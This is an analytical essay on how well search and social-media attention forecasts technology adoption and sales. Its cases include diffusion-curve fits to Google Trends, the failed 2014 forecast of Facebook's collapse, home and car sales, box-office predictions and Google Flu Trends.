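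A survey of users would show which explanation is right. Separating "what is" queries from "login" queries also helps, because the two should come from mostly different people, though the search volume for each may then fall below Google's privacy threshold.

Even real sales data leave uncertain how many people will eventually adopt a technology, which is what forecasters most want to know. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) treats this number as a key unknown that must be estimated. Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating it separately, for example from a survey of purchase intentions, and using sales to estimate only p and q. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined twelve innovations and found that the usual estimates are biased and shift systematically as later observations are added, because the data contain too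 little information for the model.

### Curves fitted to search data

Researchers have nonetheless fitted diffusion curves to large sets of search data. Bauckhage and Kersting's *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services* uses weekly Google Trends data from January 2004 to March 2013 for the names of 175 social networks and other web businesses, including Facebook, MySpace, Amazon and Spotify. Each name has a worldwide series and one for each of 45 countries, for a total of over 8,000 series.

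They fitted three curves to each: the Bass curve for new adopters, the shifted Gompertz, and the Weibull, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. The shifted Gompertz is closely related to the Bass curve, and becomes it when averaged over a population whose members differ in a particular way. Each curve has two adjustable parameters and can rise to a single peak and then fall. They then used a chi-squared test at the 5% level to check whether the gap between curve and data was larger than chance would produce.

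| Region | Shifted Gompertz | Bass | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 64% | 55% | 53% |
| South America | 71% | 59% | 62% |
| Europe | 65% | 51% | 54% |
| North America | 57% | 50% | 44% |

The figures are the shares of series that passed the test. Bauckhage and Kersting call these accurate fits for most of the data, which seems generous. A correct curve should pass about 95% of the time, so even the best of the three is wrong for roughly a third of the series, though they note that the test may be too harsh on time series. It is probably also too lenient in one way, because it is designed for counts and rejects smaller deviations when the counts are larger. Google Trends gives scores out of 100, so a curve that passes on those might well fail on the millions of searches behind them.

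Bauckhage and Kersting also found that the series were very similar. When they plotted each series by its two fitted parameters, almost 90% of the points fell into one cluster. They concluded that a service attracts growing attention for four to six years before interest "inevitably" subsides. Amazon was the clearest exception, since searches for it rose throughout the period in most countries. They also extended the curves into the future and, using the shifted Gompertz, projected that interest in Facebook would halve by 2017.

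So interest in web services often does rise and fall in a regular way, but this doesn't show that use does, and the research blurs the two. *Collective Attention to Social Media Evolves According to Diffusion Models* (Bauckhage, Kersting and Rastegarpanah, 2014), a shorter version of the paper, presents the same searches as "patterns of adoption". The longer paper measures each country's "time to adoption" as the delay between a service's first appearance in Google's data anywhere and its first appearance there. By the median delay, Russia and South Korea came last of the 45 countries. Bauckhage and Kersting reasonably attribute South Korea's place to home-grown social networks, but in both countries a domestic search engine (Yandex and Naver) was also more popular than Google.

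They defend searches as a proxy on two grounds. The first is earlier research in which search data tracked Gallup polls on political and economic issues, but that research concerns what people have on their minds, not which services they use. The second, a better argument, is that many people type a service's name to reach it. This implies that b is above zero, but it doesn't give b's size or show that it holds steady, and the two-term table shows how much both matter.

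A good fit of the Bass model to a search index would not show whether use is rising or falling either. With sales data, the model also estimates the number of eventual adopters, which converts shares into people. An index gives no such number, so the curve only has to match the index's shape, and the model's cumulative share, F, is the share of all the searches there will ever be. If F were read as a share of users, a service past its search peak would still be gaining users on its way to 100%. Bauckhage and Kersting instead read the same decline in searches as fading popularity.

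A hump is also a very common shape. The three curves are based on different explanations (imitation, differences between people, and things wearing out), yet each fits a similar share of the series. The link between the Bass curve and the shifted Gompertz shows that a population whose members differ enough can produce the Bass curve without any imitation.

Flu searches can be checked directly against doctors' reports of how many people were ill. Ormerod, Nyman and Bentley (2014), in *Nowcasting economic and social data*, picked four flu seasons in which Google Flu Trends had greatly overestimated the number of cases and four in which it had been accurate, with one of each from the United States, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. They fitted a Bass curve to the searches from each season. On average, the curve explained about 90% of the variation in the accurate seasons and 89% in the others.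 In Belgium and Switzerland, it fitted the overestimated season better.

The paper interprets p as people searching on their own account and q as people searching because others were. It found that p was larger in the accurate seasons and q was larger in the misleading ones. It suggests that a fast rise with a slow decline points to independent searching and a symmetrical hump to imitation. This might become a useful warning sign, but the evidence is only eight seasons chosen by eye from charts, and the shape of a hump is clear only once it is over.

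Later studies differ in how carefully they separate search interest from adoption. *I've Heard This Before* (2024) fitted Bass curves to Google searches for ten songs that had gone viral on TikTok and judged the model suitable for studying the "adoption" of songs, without data on who listened to them. *Deep Learning Diffusion by Search Trend* (Takahashi, Figueiredo and Favaretto, 2023) fitted the curve to searches for "deep learning", the technique behind most modern AI, in 37 countries from 2014 to early 2020, but stated that interest in a subject does not imply adoption.

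Their results support the distinction. Searches peaked on average only 2.9% later in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa than in the five largest rich economies, whereas an earlier study of product sales found a 17.9% delay in developing countries. Takahashi and colleagues argue that the delay was shorter because looking something up takes no purchasing power. The fitted peaks ranged from November 2017 in Japan to February 2019 in Colombia, all before ChatGPT, which is built on deep learning, came out in November 2022.

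## Searches for a service by name and the Facebook forecast

Bauckhage and Kersting projected that interest in Facebook, measured by searches, would halve by 2017. In January 2014 two Princeton graduate students, John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler, used search data to forecast the number of Facebook users, which anybody can check against the company's reports. They predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak user base between 2015 and 2017. Newspapers including *The Guardian* and the *Tehran Times* reported the forecast within days.

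### A model in which leaving is contagious

Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treat joining a social network as catching a disease and leaving it as recovering. They start from the SIR model, a standard description of epidemics, which divides a population of N people into three groups. S stands for the susceptible, who might join. I stands for the infected, who are the current users, and R for the recovered, who have left or refuse to join at all. The groups change as follows:

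dS/dt = −βIS/N

dI/dt = βIS/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Non-users join through contact with users, at a rate set by β, so joining is fastest when there are many of both. Users leave at a constant rate γ, regardless of what others do, much as patients recover from an illness.

Cannarella and Spechler thought a constant rate was wrong for a social network, because people join expecting to stay and lose interest when their friends do. They therefore multiplied the leaving term by R/N, the share of the population that has left or never wanted to join, and renamed the rate ν:

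dI/dt = βIS/N − νIR/N

dR/dt = νIR/N

The equation for S stays the same. In this version, called irSIR (for "infectious recovery"), people leave only through contact with those who have already left.

With this change, the model predicts that every network ends up empty. Nobody rejoins, so R keeps growing as long as there are users left and at least a few people outside to draw them away. Cannarella and Spechler acknowledge this. When they fitted the model to Facebook, the data could affect when it predicted a collapse but not whether it predicted one.

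Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, proved that the model always ends this way, then changed it so that people who had left could become open to joining again, at a rate α. If α is smaller than ν, the share of the population using the network settles at α/ν, which is half when ν = 0.03 and α = 0.015. If α is larger, everybody ends up a user. The curves for different values of α are almost identical during the growth phase and separate only near the peak, so growth data alone are of very little use for predicting whether a network will last.

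### From MySpace to Facebook

Cannarella and Spechler tested the model on MySpace because it had already risen and fallen. Its American audience peaked in 2008 at 75.9 million visitors a month and had shrunk to very little by 2011. Google searches for MySpace followed a similar path, peaking between 2007 and 2008 and falling steadily from 2009 to 2011. Searches for Facebook overtook them around April 2008, the month Facebook reportedly passed MySpace in worldwide web traffic.

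The irSIR curve fitted the MySpace searches with about 75% less squared error than the standard SIR curve. Some of that gain may come from irSIR's extra adjustable number, the starting size of R. A good fit to one network, picked because it had collapsed, is weak evidence that another network will collapse.

In early October 2012, searches for Facebook jumped by about 20% in less than a week and stayed at the higher level. Cannarella and Spechler judged that real interest wouldn't change this way and attributed the jump to an update to Google's search engine on 5 October, though they knew of no public explanation of how it could have affected Google Trends. They multiplied all later scores by 0.804 to remove the jump before using the data.

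Some correction was reasonable, since searches for Twitter also jumped. But the Twitter jump was smaller, which fits poorly with the method's assumption that the update raised all searches in the same proportion. The correction doesn't change the percentage fall during 2013, but it lowers the whole year relative to early 2012, so the decline looks further advanced.

Cannarella and Spechler then extended the fitted curve into the future to find when Facebook would fall to 20% of its peak. They also gave the earliest and latest dates from curves with up to 15% more squared error than the best fit.

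| Curve | Share of the population in R at the start | Leaving rate ν, per week | Date at 20% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 1 in a billion | 0.082 | July 2014 |
| Best fit | 2.4 in a million | 0.050 | January 2015 |
| Latest | 410 in a million | 0.027 | February 2016 |

Cannarella and Spechler give December 2014 for the best fit in their text, but a range of 2015 to 2017 in their conclusion. The earliest and latest curves match the data almost as well as the best one, although their starting shares of leavers and refusers differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. Cannarella and Spechler point out that without the scores after 2012, a Facebook that stayed the same size forever would also have fitted. The model's information about people leaving Facebook came almost entirely from about one year of falling searches.

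### What happened to the number of users

Facebook's owner, now called Meta, reports monthly and daily users every year. The monthly figure for 2017 comes from the German broadcaster DW.

| December | Monthly users | Share of them using mobile devices | Daily users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.23 billion | 77% | 757 million | Meta |
| 2014 | 1.39 billion | 86% | 890 million | Meta |
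| 2015 | 1.59 billion | 91% | 1.04 billion | Meta |
| 2016 | 1.86 billion | 94% | 1.23 billion | Meta |
| 2017 | 2.13 billion | – | 1.40 billion | Meta, DW |

An 80% loss from the 2013 level would have left Facebook with about 250 million monthly users. It had 1.39 billion at the end of 2014, around the best-fit date, and by the end of 2017 it had 73% more than in 2013.

Cannarella and Spechler had argued that searches are a better gauge of a network's health than membership, because people with abandoned accounts don't search for it. That is a fair criticism of counting registered accounts, but it doesn't defend the forecast, because Meta's figures count people who used Facebook during the month or on the day. Daily users rose from 62% to 66% of monthly users. Facebook came closest to a decline at the end of the period, when, according to DW, daily users in the United States and Canada fell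 for the first time and people worldwide spent less time on the site.

### How people reached Facebook

Searches probably fell because people moved to mobile apps, which they open without a Google search. Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* (2014) gave this explanation, saying that early users had searched for "Facebook" or "Facebook Login" but most now opened the app on their phones.

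Facebook use shifted towards mobile devices in 2013, the same year as the fall in searches that drove the forecast. According to Meta, monthly mobile users grew by 39% that year while all monthly users grew by 16%, raising the mobile share from about 64% to 77%.

In 2014 the number of people who used Facebook only on mobile devices rose from 296 million, according to Neowin's *Facebook user base grows by 13 percent*, to 526 million, according to VentureBeat. Subtracting them from all monthly users leaves about 930 million people who used Facebook on a computer at the end of 2013 and about 860 million a year later. An index that tracked only computer users would have fallen by roughly 7% in a year when Facebook grew by 13%. (Some mobile-only users will have used a browser rather than the app, so the split is rough.)

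Years later, Fortune (2018) reported falling visits to Facebook's website. SimilarWeb, a firm that estimates web traffic, attributed the fall to users still moving from browsers to apps while total use of Facebook rose. It is unclear how much bookmarks and address autocomplete added to the effect.

### The share of searches that are navigational

Other estimates of the navigational share range well beyond Broder's. Bauckhage and Kersting took their figure of "over 25%" from *Understanding and Predicting Personal Navigation* (Teevan, Liebling and Geetha, 2011), which cites Broder's 2001 survey, so the figure predates Facebook.

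Teevan and colleagues based their own estimates on about 70 million Bing searches from 2010. They found 390 popular queries after which nearly everybody clicked the same result. The most common were "facebook", "youtube" and "myspace", and together the 390 queries made up 12% of all searches. Adding searches that one person repeatedly used to reach the same page, even if other people used the same words differently, raised the total to over 21%.

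Hu, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Market or Markets?*, used a stricter rule. They recorded the browsing of 926 Americans in late 2020 and counted a Google search as navigational only if its text almost exactly matched the name of the next site the person visited. Under this rule, which would probably exclude even "facebook login", 7.1% of searches were navigational. *The retrieval effectiveness of search engines on navigational queries* cites a much higher estimate, about 40%, from a 2006 study of three German search engines.

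SparkToro's *New Research* (2024) gives the most recent large estimate, that a third of searches are for a site by name. It covers about 130,000 American devices between January 2023 and September 2024. A language model sorted the queries and agreed with a person's labels 96% of the time in a test. But the data leave out queries with fewer than 100 searches, and rare queries are less likely to be names of sites, so a third is probably too high for all searches. "Facebook" was still among the 148 terms that made up almost 15% of the searches counted.

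For forecasting Facebook's use, the share of all searches made to reach a particular site matters less than the share of searches for "Facebook" made to reach Facebook. The closest measurement is from Teevan and colleagues, who found that when people searched for one of 390 navigational queries and clicked something, they chose the result most commonly associated with that query 72% of the time. So searches for Facebook in 2010 probably came largely from people on their way to use it. The forecast went wrong by assuming that those people would keep searching for it at the same rate.

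### Facebook's reply

On 23 January 2014, less than a week after the paper appeared, the Facebook data scientists Mike Develin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor published a parody called "Debunking Princeton", which Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* quotes at length. The three found a strong correlation between universities' undergraduate enrolment and their Google Trends scores. They then extrapolated Princeton's falling score to predict that the university would have half its students by 2018 and none by 2021. They also extrapolated a decline in searches for "air" to predict that the planet would run out of air by 2060. According to The Irish Times' *Right back at you*, they added that they did not expect either outcome and wanted to show that "not all research is created equal".

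The parody is right that a falling search index does not become a forecast of users just because the two once moved together, and Facebook's scientists were right that data on actual use would have been better. But the comparison is unfair to Cannarella and Spechler, because many Facebook users googled "Facebook" each time they visited, while students don't google "Princeton" each time they go to a lecture. The parody's correlation was also across universities, and large ones attract more searches. It doesn't show whether one university's enrolment follows its own searches over time, which is the kind of match that Cannarella and Spechler had at least shown for MySpace.

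Bauckhage and Kersting answered the reply in *Strong Regularities in Growth and Decline of Popularity of Social Media Services*. They agreed that forecasts from search data need caution, but rejected the suggestion that searches carry no information about engagement and noted that Facebook's scientists had published no engagement data of their own. Both criticisms seem right. However, they were wrong to say that their own results seemed to "corroborate" the Princeton forecast, because both forecasts used Google searches for Facebook and so shared any error in treating searches as a measure of users.

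Their own projection, which covered only searches, may have been more accurate. Bizz Buzz's *People's interest in FB searches dwindling* (2022) repeats an analysis by the website BanklessTimes in which searches for "Facebook" fell by 87% in a decade, although 1.93 billion people used Facebook daily in late 2021. The analysis is second-hand and its method is unclear, but the move to apps would produce a large fall in searches even as use grew.

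A third forecast from early 2014, by Bruno Ribeiro at Carnegie Mellon University, instead used web traffic data from Alexa, a company whose browser toolbar tracked volunteers' visits. It predicted that interest in Facebook would stay constant for years. Ribeiro's model also let inactive users return. Bauckhage and Kersting objected, correctly, that people who install such a toolbar are more technical than average, but the forecast was much closer to what happened than Cannarella and Spechler's.

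### When searches for a name track use

Searches for a service's name are a reasonable guide to its use if most users reach it through a search engine and their habits stay steady. MySpace probably came close to meeting these conditions. It lost its audience between 2008 and 2011, before most people had moved their social networking to phones, and the fall in searches was consistent with separate audience figures.

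Searches for a rival service are a useful check. If people start using bookmarks, searches for both services should fall together. Searches for Facebook rose as those for MySpace fell, which is better evidence of people switching than a fall alone. Cooney and colleagues describe a later study that applied the irSIR model to searches in Japan, where Facebook displaced a local network called Mixi. Comparing searches for two services can still mislead if one service's users move to an app sooner than the other's.

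Rising searches are easier to interpret than falling ones when a service is new and available only in a browser, because a rise in "login" searches must come mostly from people trying to use it. Even then, the searches don't measure the number of users. This also applies to searches for ChatGPT, another of SparkToro's 148 top terms.

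## Whether attention forecasts purchases better than past sales do

It took several years for Cannarella and Spechler's Facebook forecast to fail, because it was about future users. Researchers can test forecasts of car, house and cinema ticket sales much sooner by holding back some past sales figures, forecasting them from searches or posts, and measuring the errors. They then forecast the same figures from earlier sales alone. If that forecast is just as accurate, the searches or posts have added nothing.

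### Testing for a lead

The simplest test correlates each month's sales with the same month's searches, then with searches one month earlier, then two, and so on. If the correlation is highest at two months, searches seem to lead sales by two months. However, any two growing series will correlate strongly at almost any shift.

The figures below are invented. They show searches for sourdough recipes and sales of electric bikes, both in thousands, over ten months.

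| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourdough searches | 10 | 16 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 32 | 34 | 40 | 42 | 48 |
| Electric bikes sold | 20 | 21 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 33 | 34 | 39 | 40 | 45 |

Sourdough searches do not forecast bike sales any better than assuming a rise of 3 a month, even though bike sales have a correlation of 0.98 with both the same month's searches and the previous month's. Bike sales rose by 3 on average in the month after searches rose by 6, and by the same average in the month after searches rose by only 2. Changes in searches therefore have a correlation of exactly zero with the next month's changes in bike sales.

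The Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, deals with this by giving past sales the first chance to explain current ones. With two months of history it uses the equation

y(t) = a + b₁y(t−1) + b₂y(t−2) + c₁x(t−1) + c₂x(t−2) + error

where y is sales and x is searches. If c₁ and c₂ are both zero, past searches add nothing to past sales. The test measures whether the estimates are further from zero than chance would explain, and if they are, economists say that searches "Granger-cause" sales. The phrase is unfortunate. If a carmaker announces a discount that starts next month, people may google the car today and buy it in four weeks, and the searches would pass the test without having caused a single sale. Analysts also tend to run the test on the same data that they used to estimate the equation, so a pass does not guarantee a good forecast.

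The best test is to forecast periods that the model has not seen. An analyst might estimate a model on weeks 1 to 100, forecast week 103, then move both forward a week and repeat until the data run out. Each forecast may use only what was known at the time, so the forecast for week 103 can't use searches from week 101. A nowcast, which estimates the current week's sales, may use that week's searches. The analyst then divides the model's average error by that of a baseline forecast, and a ratio below 1 means the model did better.

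The result depends heavily on the baseline. *What Can Search Predict?* (Goel, 2009) gives the example of forecasting cloud in Cold Bay, Alaska, with 97% accuracy. The town has about ten sunny days a year, so always predicting cloud is just as accurate.

### House sales

Buying a house takes months and nearly everybody looks online first, so if searches predict any purchases, they should predict home sales. Wu and Brynjolfsson forecast quarterly sales of existing homes in the 50 American states and Washington, D.C. Their baseline model used earlier sales, earlier house prices, population, the state and the season. A second model added Google's index for searches about estate agents or property listings. They chose the search categories using data from 2006 to 2008 and tested both models on data from 2009 to the third quarter of 2011.

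| Forecast | Average error without searches | Average error with searches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter, by state | 17.4% | 17.0% | 2.3% |
| Next quarter, by state | 18.5% | 17.2% | 7.1% |

Wu and Brynjolfsson also added up their search model's state forecasts and compared the totals with forecasts from the National Association of Realtors, the trade body for American estate agents. Over ten quarters, the search model's average error in forecasting the next quarter's national sales was 8.4%, which was 23.6% lower than the realtors' 11.0%.

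The 7.1% is the fairer measure of what searches add, because the two models differ only in the search data. The realtors may have done badly for other reasons. They forecast too many sales in 20 of the 22 quarters from 2006 to 2011, by 7.8% on average, and lowering their forecasts to correct for this would probably have closed part of the gap. For the current quarter, the search model was not significantly better than the realtors. The test period was also unusual because it fell during and just after one of the worst housing slumps in American history.

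Still, adding searches did improve the forecasts, and the gain was larger for the next quarter than for the current one. Wu and Brynjolfsson suggest that this is because homes take so long to sell. The average American home took ten months to sell in 2011, so owners looking for an agent in spring might complete the sale in winter. Wu and Brynjolfsson also point out that the baseline is less accurate further ahead, which leaves more room for searches to improve it. The gains came mostly in states with many sales, and adding searches did not help in states with few.

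### Cars

Cars come close to houses in cost and in how long buyers think about them. Hybrid cars are also one of the few new technologies whose adoption researchers have compared with searches in detail. *A comparative study of hype cycles among actors within the socio-technical system* (Jun, 2012) used hybrids to compare how attention rises and falls among the different groups involved in a technology. Jun has also described consumers' searches for hybrids as a bell curve that contains a burst of hype and then a slump. The fits of the Bass curve showed that a hump like this has many possible explanations.

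*A study of the method using search traffic to analyze new technology adoption* (Jun, Yeom and Son, 2014) compares searches for a technology's name with searches for brand names, and separately examines queries that include a product feature. Brand searches should include fewer people who will never adopt the technology, since someone who types "Prius" already has a particular car in mind.

Even brand searches can rise or fall for reasons that also affect sales. Thoenes and Gores, in *Attention, Media and Fuel Efficiency*, used weekly American data to show that local newspaper coverage, changes in petrol prices and especially record prices raised searches for hybrids. Expensive petrol gives people a reason both to look up hybrids and to buy one. Search data might therefore add little to a forecast that already includes petrol prices.

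In *Does Online Search Predict Sales?*, von Graevenitz, Helmers and colleagues (2016) tried to separate searches made before buying a car from those made by owners afterwards and those made by fans who will never buy. They covered 205 car models in Germany, monthly from 2004 to 2014, and 226 in the UK, weekly from 2004 to 2011. Past sales helped them account for owners' searches, and searches for the manufacturer's name helped them account for fans' searches.

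In 2009 the German and British governments paid people to scrap old cars and buy new ones. Germany paid €2,500 for a car over nine years old. The subsidy should have increased searches by buyers but not by owners or fans, so it helped von Graevenitz and colleagues to show how much of a rise in searches comes from people who intend to buy. They also removed seasonal patterns and allowed for shocks common to all cars, since car sales and searches both drift over time.

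In Germany, a rise of one standard deviation in a model's search index was associated with monthly sales 16.5% above average. In the UK, the figure was 4% of weekly sales. The previous month's searches in Germany still helped predict sales after accounting for past sales, which is evidence that searches lead sales by a short time. Simpler regressions on the same data showed no effect of searches in Germany and an effect about six times too large in the UK.

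These percentages are averages over very different cars. Searches for the Mercedes A-Class jumped after a 2012 redesign meant to attract younger buyers, but its sales did not rise to match, and the estimated effect of searches on sales for that car was negative. Von Graevenitz and colleagues estimated relationships within the data and did not test forecasts on held-back months, so their percentages do not show how much search data would improve a forecast.

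Du, Hu and Damangir (2014), in *Leveraging Trends in Online Searches for Product Features in Market Response Modeling*, collected searches about features such as fuel economy, acceleration and running costs for 80 vehicles sold in the United States from 2004 to April 2011. When searches about fuel economy rose, sales became more sensitive to a car's mileage. Adding the feature searches to the sales model substantially improved its fit, both on the data used to estimate it and on data held back for testing. This is a more modest use of attention than forecasting a technology's rise, and perhaps a more sensible one, because the searches indicate what buyers care about while the model still relies on sales records.

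Some of the best-known evidence for search data is Varian and Choi's work on total American sales of vehicles and parts. In *Demand forecasting with user-generated online information*, Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2018) reran the 2012 version of that experiment with three more baselines. The first repeats last month's figure. The second, simple exponential smoothing, averages past sales and gives recent months more weight. The third, Holt-Winters, also tracks the trend and the season.

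| Method | Average error, June 2005 to July 2011 | Average error in the recession, December 2007 to June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, past sales only | 6.34% | 8.87% |
| Original model with searches | 5.67% | 6.97% |
| Repeat last month | 6.88% | 5.87% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 6.70% | 5.75% |
| Holt-Winters | 4.37% | 4.84% |

Adding search data reduced the original model's error by about a tenth overall and by a fifth in the recession, the gain that enthusiasts quote. But Holt-Winters, a method from around 1960 that runs in a spreadsheet, did better in both periods without search data. In the recession, even repeating last month's number beat the model with searches. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the methods cannot be ranked reliably from this experiment, but the results do remove the original reason for thinking that searches were needed.

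### Films, games and songs

A new film has no past sales, so a forecaster must use something else, such as its budget. In 2009 Goel and four colleagues at Yahoo used Yahoo searches to forecast the opening weekend of films, the first month's sales of video games and the rank of songs on the Billboard Hot 100, an American music chart. They forecast days to weeks ahead.

Searches alone predicted all three. However, Goel reports that baseline models built from public data often did better, and that adding searches generally improved them modestly. For films, the public data included the budget, the number of screens and prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a game in which players trade films with play money. In the version the group published in 2010, the gain from adding searches ranged from modest to dramatic. It was largest for games that were not sequels, because they had no predecessor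 whose sales could be used in the forecast.

Goel and colleagues concluded that search data are cheap, fast and available for almost anything, and that this may matter more than any superior accuracy. That seems right, but Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes, in their 2016 conference talk *Forecasting demand with internet searches and (social media shares)*, listed the group's 2010 paper among studies that did not test their models on unseen data. If so, even the modest gains it reported may be slightly overstated.

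The most famous claim about films is based on Twitter posts. BuzzFeed News' *How To Predict A Box Office Hit* reported that a 2010 HP Labs study made forecasts that were "97.3% accurate", but the figure measures how well an equation fitted the data. Sitaram Asur and Bernardo Huberman counted 2.89 million tweets about 24 films, then related opening takings to the number of tweets on each of the seven days before release and the number of cinemas. These eight predictors accounted for 97.3% of the variation among the 24 films, after a correction for the number of predictors. The takings also varied enormously, and the number of cinemas alone separates a blockbuster from a small release. Hollywood Stock Exchange prices, combined with the number of cinemas, accounted for 96.5%.

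Two years later Felix Wong, Soumya Sen and Mung Chiang compared opinions on Twitter with ratings on the film sites IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. They found that Twitter users were more positive about films than other internet users, and that many enthusiastic tweets did not guarantee high box-office revenue. Their results show that people who tweet about a film are a poor sample of its audience, but do not directly refute Asur and Huberman, because they concern the tone of tweets more than the number.

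Wikipedia activity allows earlier forecasts. *Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success Based on Wikipedia Activity* (Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész, 2013) modelled the opening takings of 312 films released in the United States in 2010, using the number of views, edits and editors of each film's article and the number of cinemas showing the film. A month before release, the model explained about 77% of the variation in takings, and it predicted hits better than flops. A distributor may not settle the number of cinemas until shortly before release, so a forecaster working a month ahead would have had slightly less information.

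Studios spend heavily on advertising films they expect to do well, which makes all these results hard to interpret. In a marketing post, Google (2013) wrote that a film with 250,000 more searches than a similar film in the week before release was likely to take up to $4.3 million more on its opening weekend, and that one with 20,000 more clicks on search advertisements could take up to $7.5 million more. The second figure works out at $375 a click, or more than forty tickets, which is too many for the click itself to have sold. Clicks, searches and ticket sales probably all increase with the appeal of the film and the size of the campaign, which the studio already knows. BuzzFeed News describes the same problem with Facebook, where an analysis found that most views of films' pages came from paid advertisements.

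### The notice that firms need

Schaer and colleagues reviewed 61 studies that forecast sales, tourism, unemployment, illness and other quantities from online data. Of these, 95% reported that online data helped, but only 18% used what the reviewers considered adequate baselines. Only 31% forecast more than one period ahead, though a forecast is useful to a manufacturer only if it arrives in time to change an order.

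They then ran their own test on weekly worldwide sales of 78 video games. Their model combined past sales with Google searches for each game's title, using only searches that would have been available when the forecast was due. The table gives each model's average error relative to a forecast that repeats the last known week's sales. Each model used the latest 20 weeks of data.

| Method | 1 week ahead | 3 weeks ahead | 6 weeks ahead |
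|---|---|---|---|
| Past sales and searches | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Past sales only, same type of model | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Repeat the last known week | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every other method was less accurate than repeating the last figure, and the model with searches was 18% to 25% worse. Adding searches improved the same type of model at three and six weeks, so a researcher who stopped at the second row could have reported a success, as many of the 61 studies did. With 52 weeks of data, the search model almost matched repetition, and at six weeks it was 1.5% better, too little to mean much. Letting the model see the current week's searches, as a nowcast would, reduced its errors slightly but not enough to beat repetition.

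Schaer and colleagues expected searches to help most early in a game's life, when more searches come from buyers, but they found the reverse. Between 28 and 35 weeks after launch, the model with searches had errors 67% larger than those of repetition. After a year, they were only 11% larger. The test could not start before about week 28 because each model first needed a run of data. The rush of sales around a game's launch is usually over by then, so the test leaves out the weeks when searches might have been most useful.

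They repeated the exercise with 63 company videos on YouTube, using shares on Facebook, Twitter, Google+ and LinkedIn to forecast daily views. The errors were 16% to 32% larger than those from repetition. In hourly data, adding the shares to a model made its forecasts worse in every case.

Part of the explanation is that people often search for a cheap product and buy it on the same day, so their searches give forecasters no advance notice. The search data may also be partly at fault, because the Google Trends index varies so much between samples. Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi also studied video games and concluded that the value of search volumes for modelling sales over time "should not be exaggerated".

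### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends had the longest public test of any forecast from search data. It tracked flu rather than purchases, but for years it could be checked every week against independent reports from doctors, and no technology forecast has had such a check. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness after a delay of one to two weeks, and Google launched the service in 2008 to provide earlier estimates.

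Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and the CDC described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and tested each one separately to see how well its weekly frequency tracked the CDC figures in nine regions. They ranked the queries and kept the best 45, because adding more made the estimates worse. A one-variable equation then turned the combined frequency of those queries into an estimate of doctor visits:

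logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + error

Here P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that used the chosen queries, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), a standard transformation for shares. They estimated the equation on data from 2003 to 2007 and checked it on the 2007–08 season, when its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures. The estimates were ready within about a day.

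Schaer and colleagues note that the paper reported no baseline. Flu changes fairly smoothly from week to week, so last week's level is a good guide to this week's. Goel pointed out in November 2009 that simple statistical models did about as well as search data, and often better.

In spring 2009, Google Flu Trends greatly underestimated the H1N1 pandemic, which was caused by a new strain and came outside the usual flu season. Google changed the search queries it used that September, but the estimates later drifted too high. In the winter of 2012–13, they were roughly twice the level that the CDC reported.

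David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that Google Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. One of the two main reasons they gave was the way queries were selected. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to match, many queries were bound to fit by luck. Ginsberg's team had already removed some of these, such as searches about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with flu's. Queries that track winter rather than flu stop working when flu arrives in another season, as it did in spring 2009.

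The other reason was that Google kept changing its search engine. It began to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms, and both changes probably increased the number of flu-related queries without any rise in illness. This resembles the jump in Facebook searches in 2012, but in the flu case doctors' reports revealed the error. Flu news would also have prompted some searches.

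Lazer and colleagues also compared Google Flu Trends with a forecast made only from old CDC figures. Even figures three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu, but combining the two worked better than using either alone.

| Estimate of current flu | Average error (percentage points of doctor visits) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Past CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

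Adding searches to the CDC figures reduced the error by a quarter, so the searches did contain information about flu. The mistake was to use them instead of the official data. Including recent CDC figures lets a model adjust when searches start to run high, because last month's error can be measured. Tobias Preis and Suzy Moat similarly found in 2014 that a continually re-estimated model combining searches with past flu levels had errors 16% to 53% smaller than one using past flu levels alone, depending on how many weeks of data it used. Google stopped publishing its flu estimates in 2015.

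### Products and horizons with a lead

Attention seems to give a useful lead on purchases only when people start looking long before they buy or when the product has no sales record. The gap between looking and buying gives a lead of about a quarter for houses and perhaps a month for cars. Among the studies that Schaer and colleagues reviewed, Dean Fantazzini and Zhamal Toktamysova found searches particularly helpful for forecasting car sales at longer horizons, and Roberto Rivera's study of tourism beat its baseline twelve months ahead but not at shorter horizons. Some long-range results are less impressive than they look. For example, one forecast of unemployment twelve months ahead used searches from no more than four months before the month being forecast, so the data would not have been available when the forecast had to be made.

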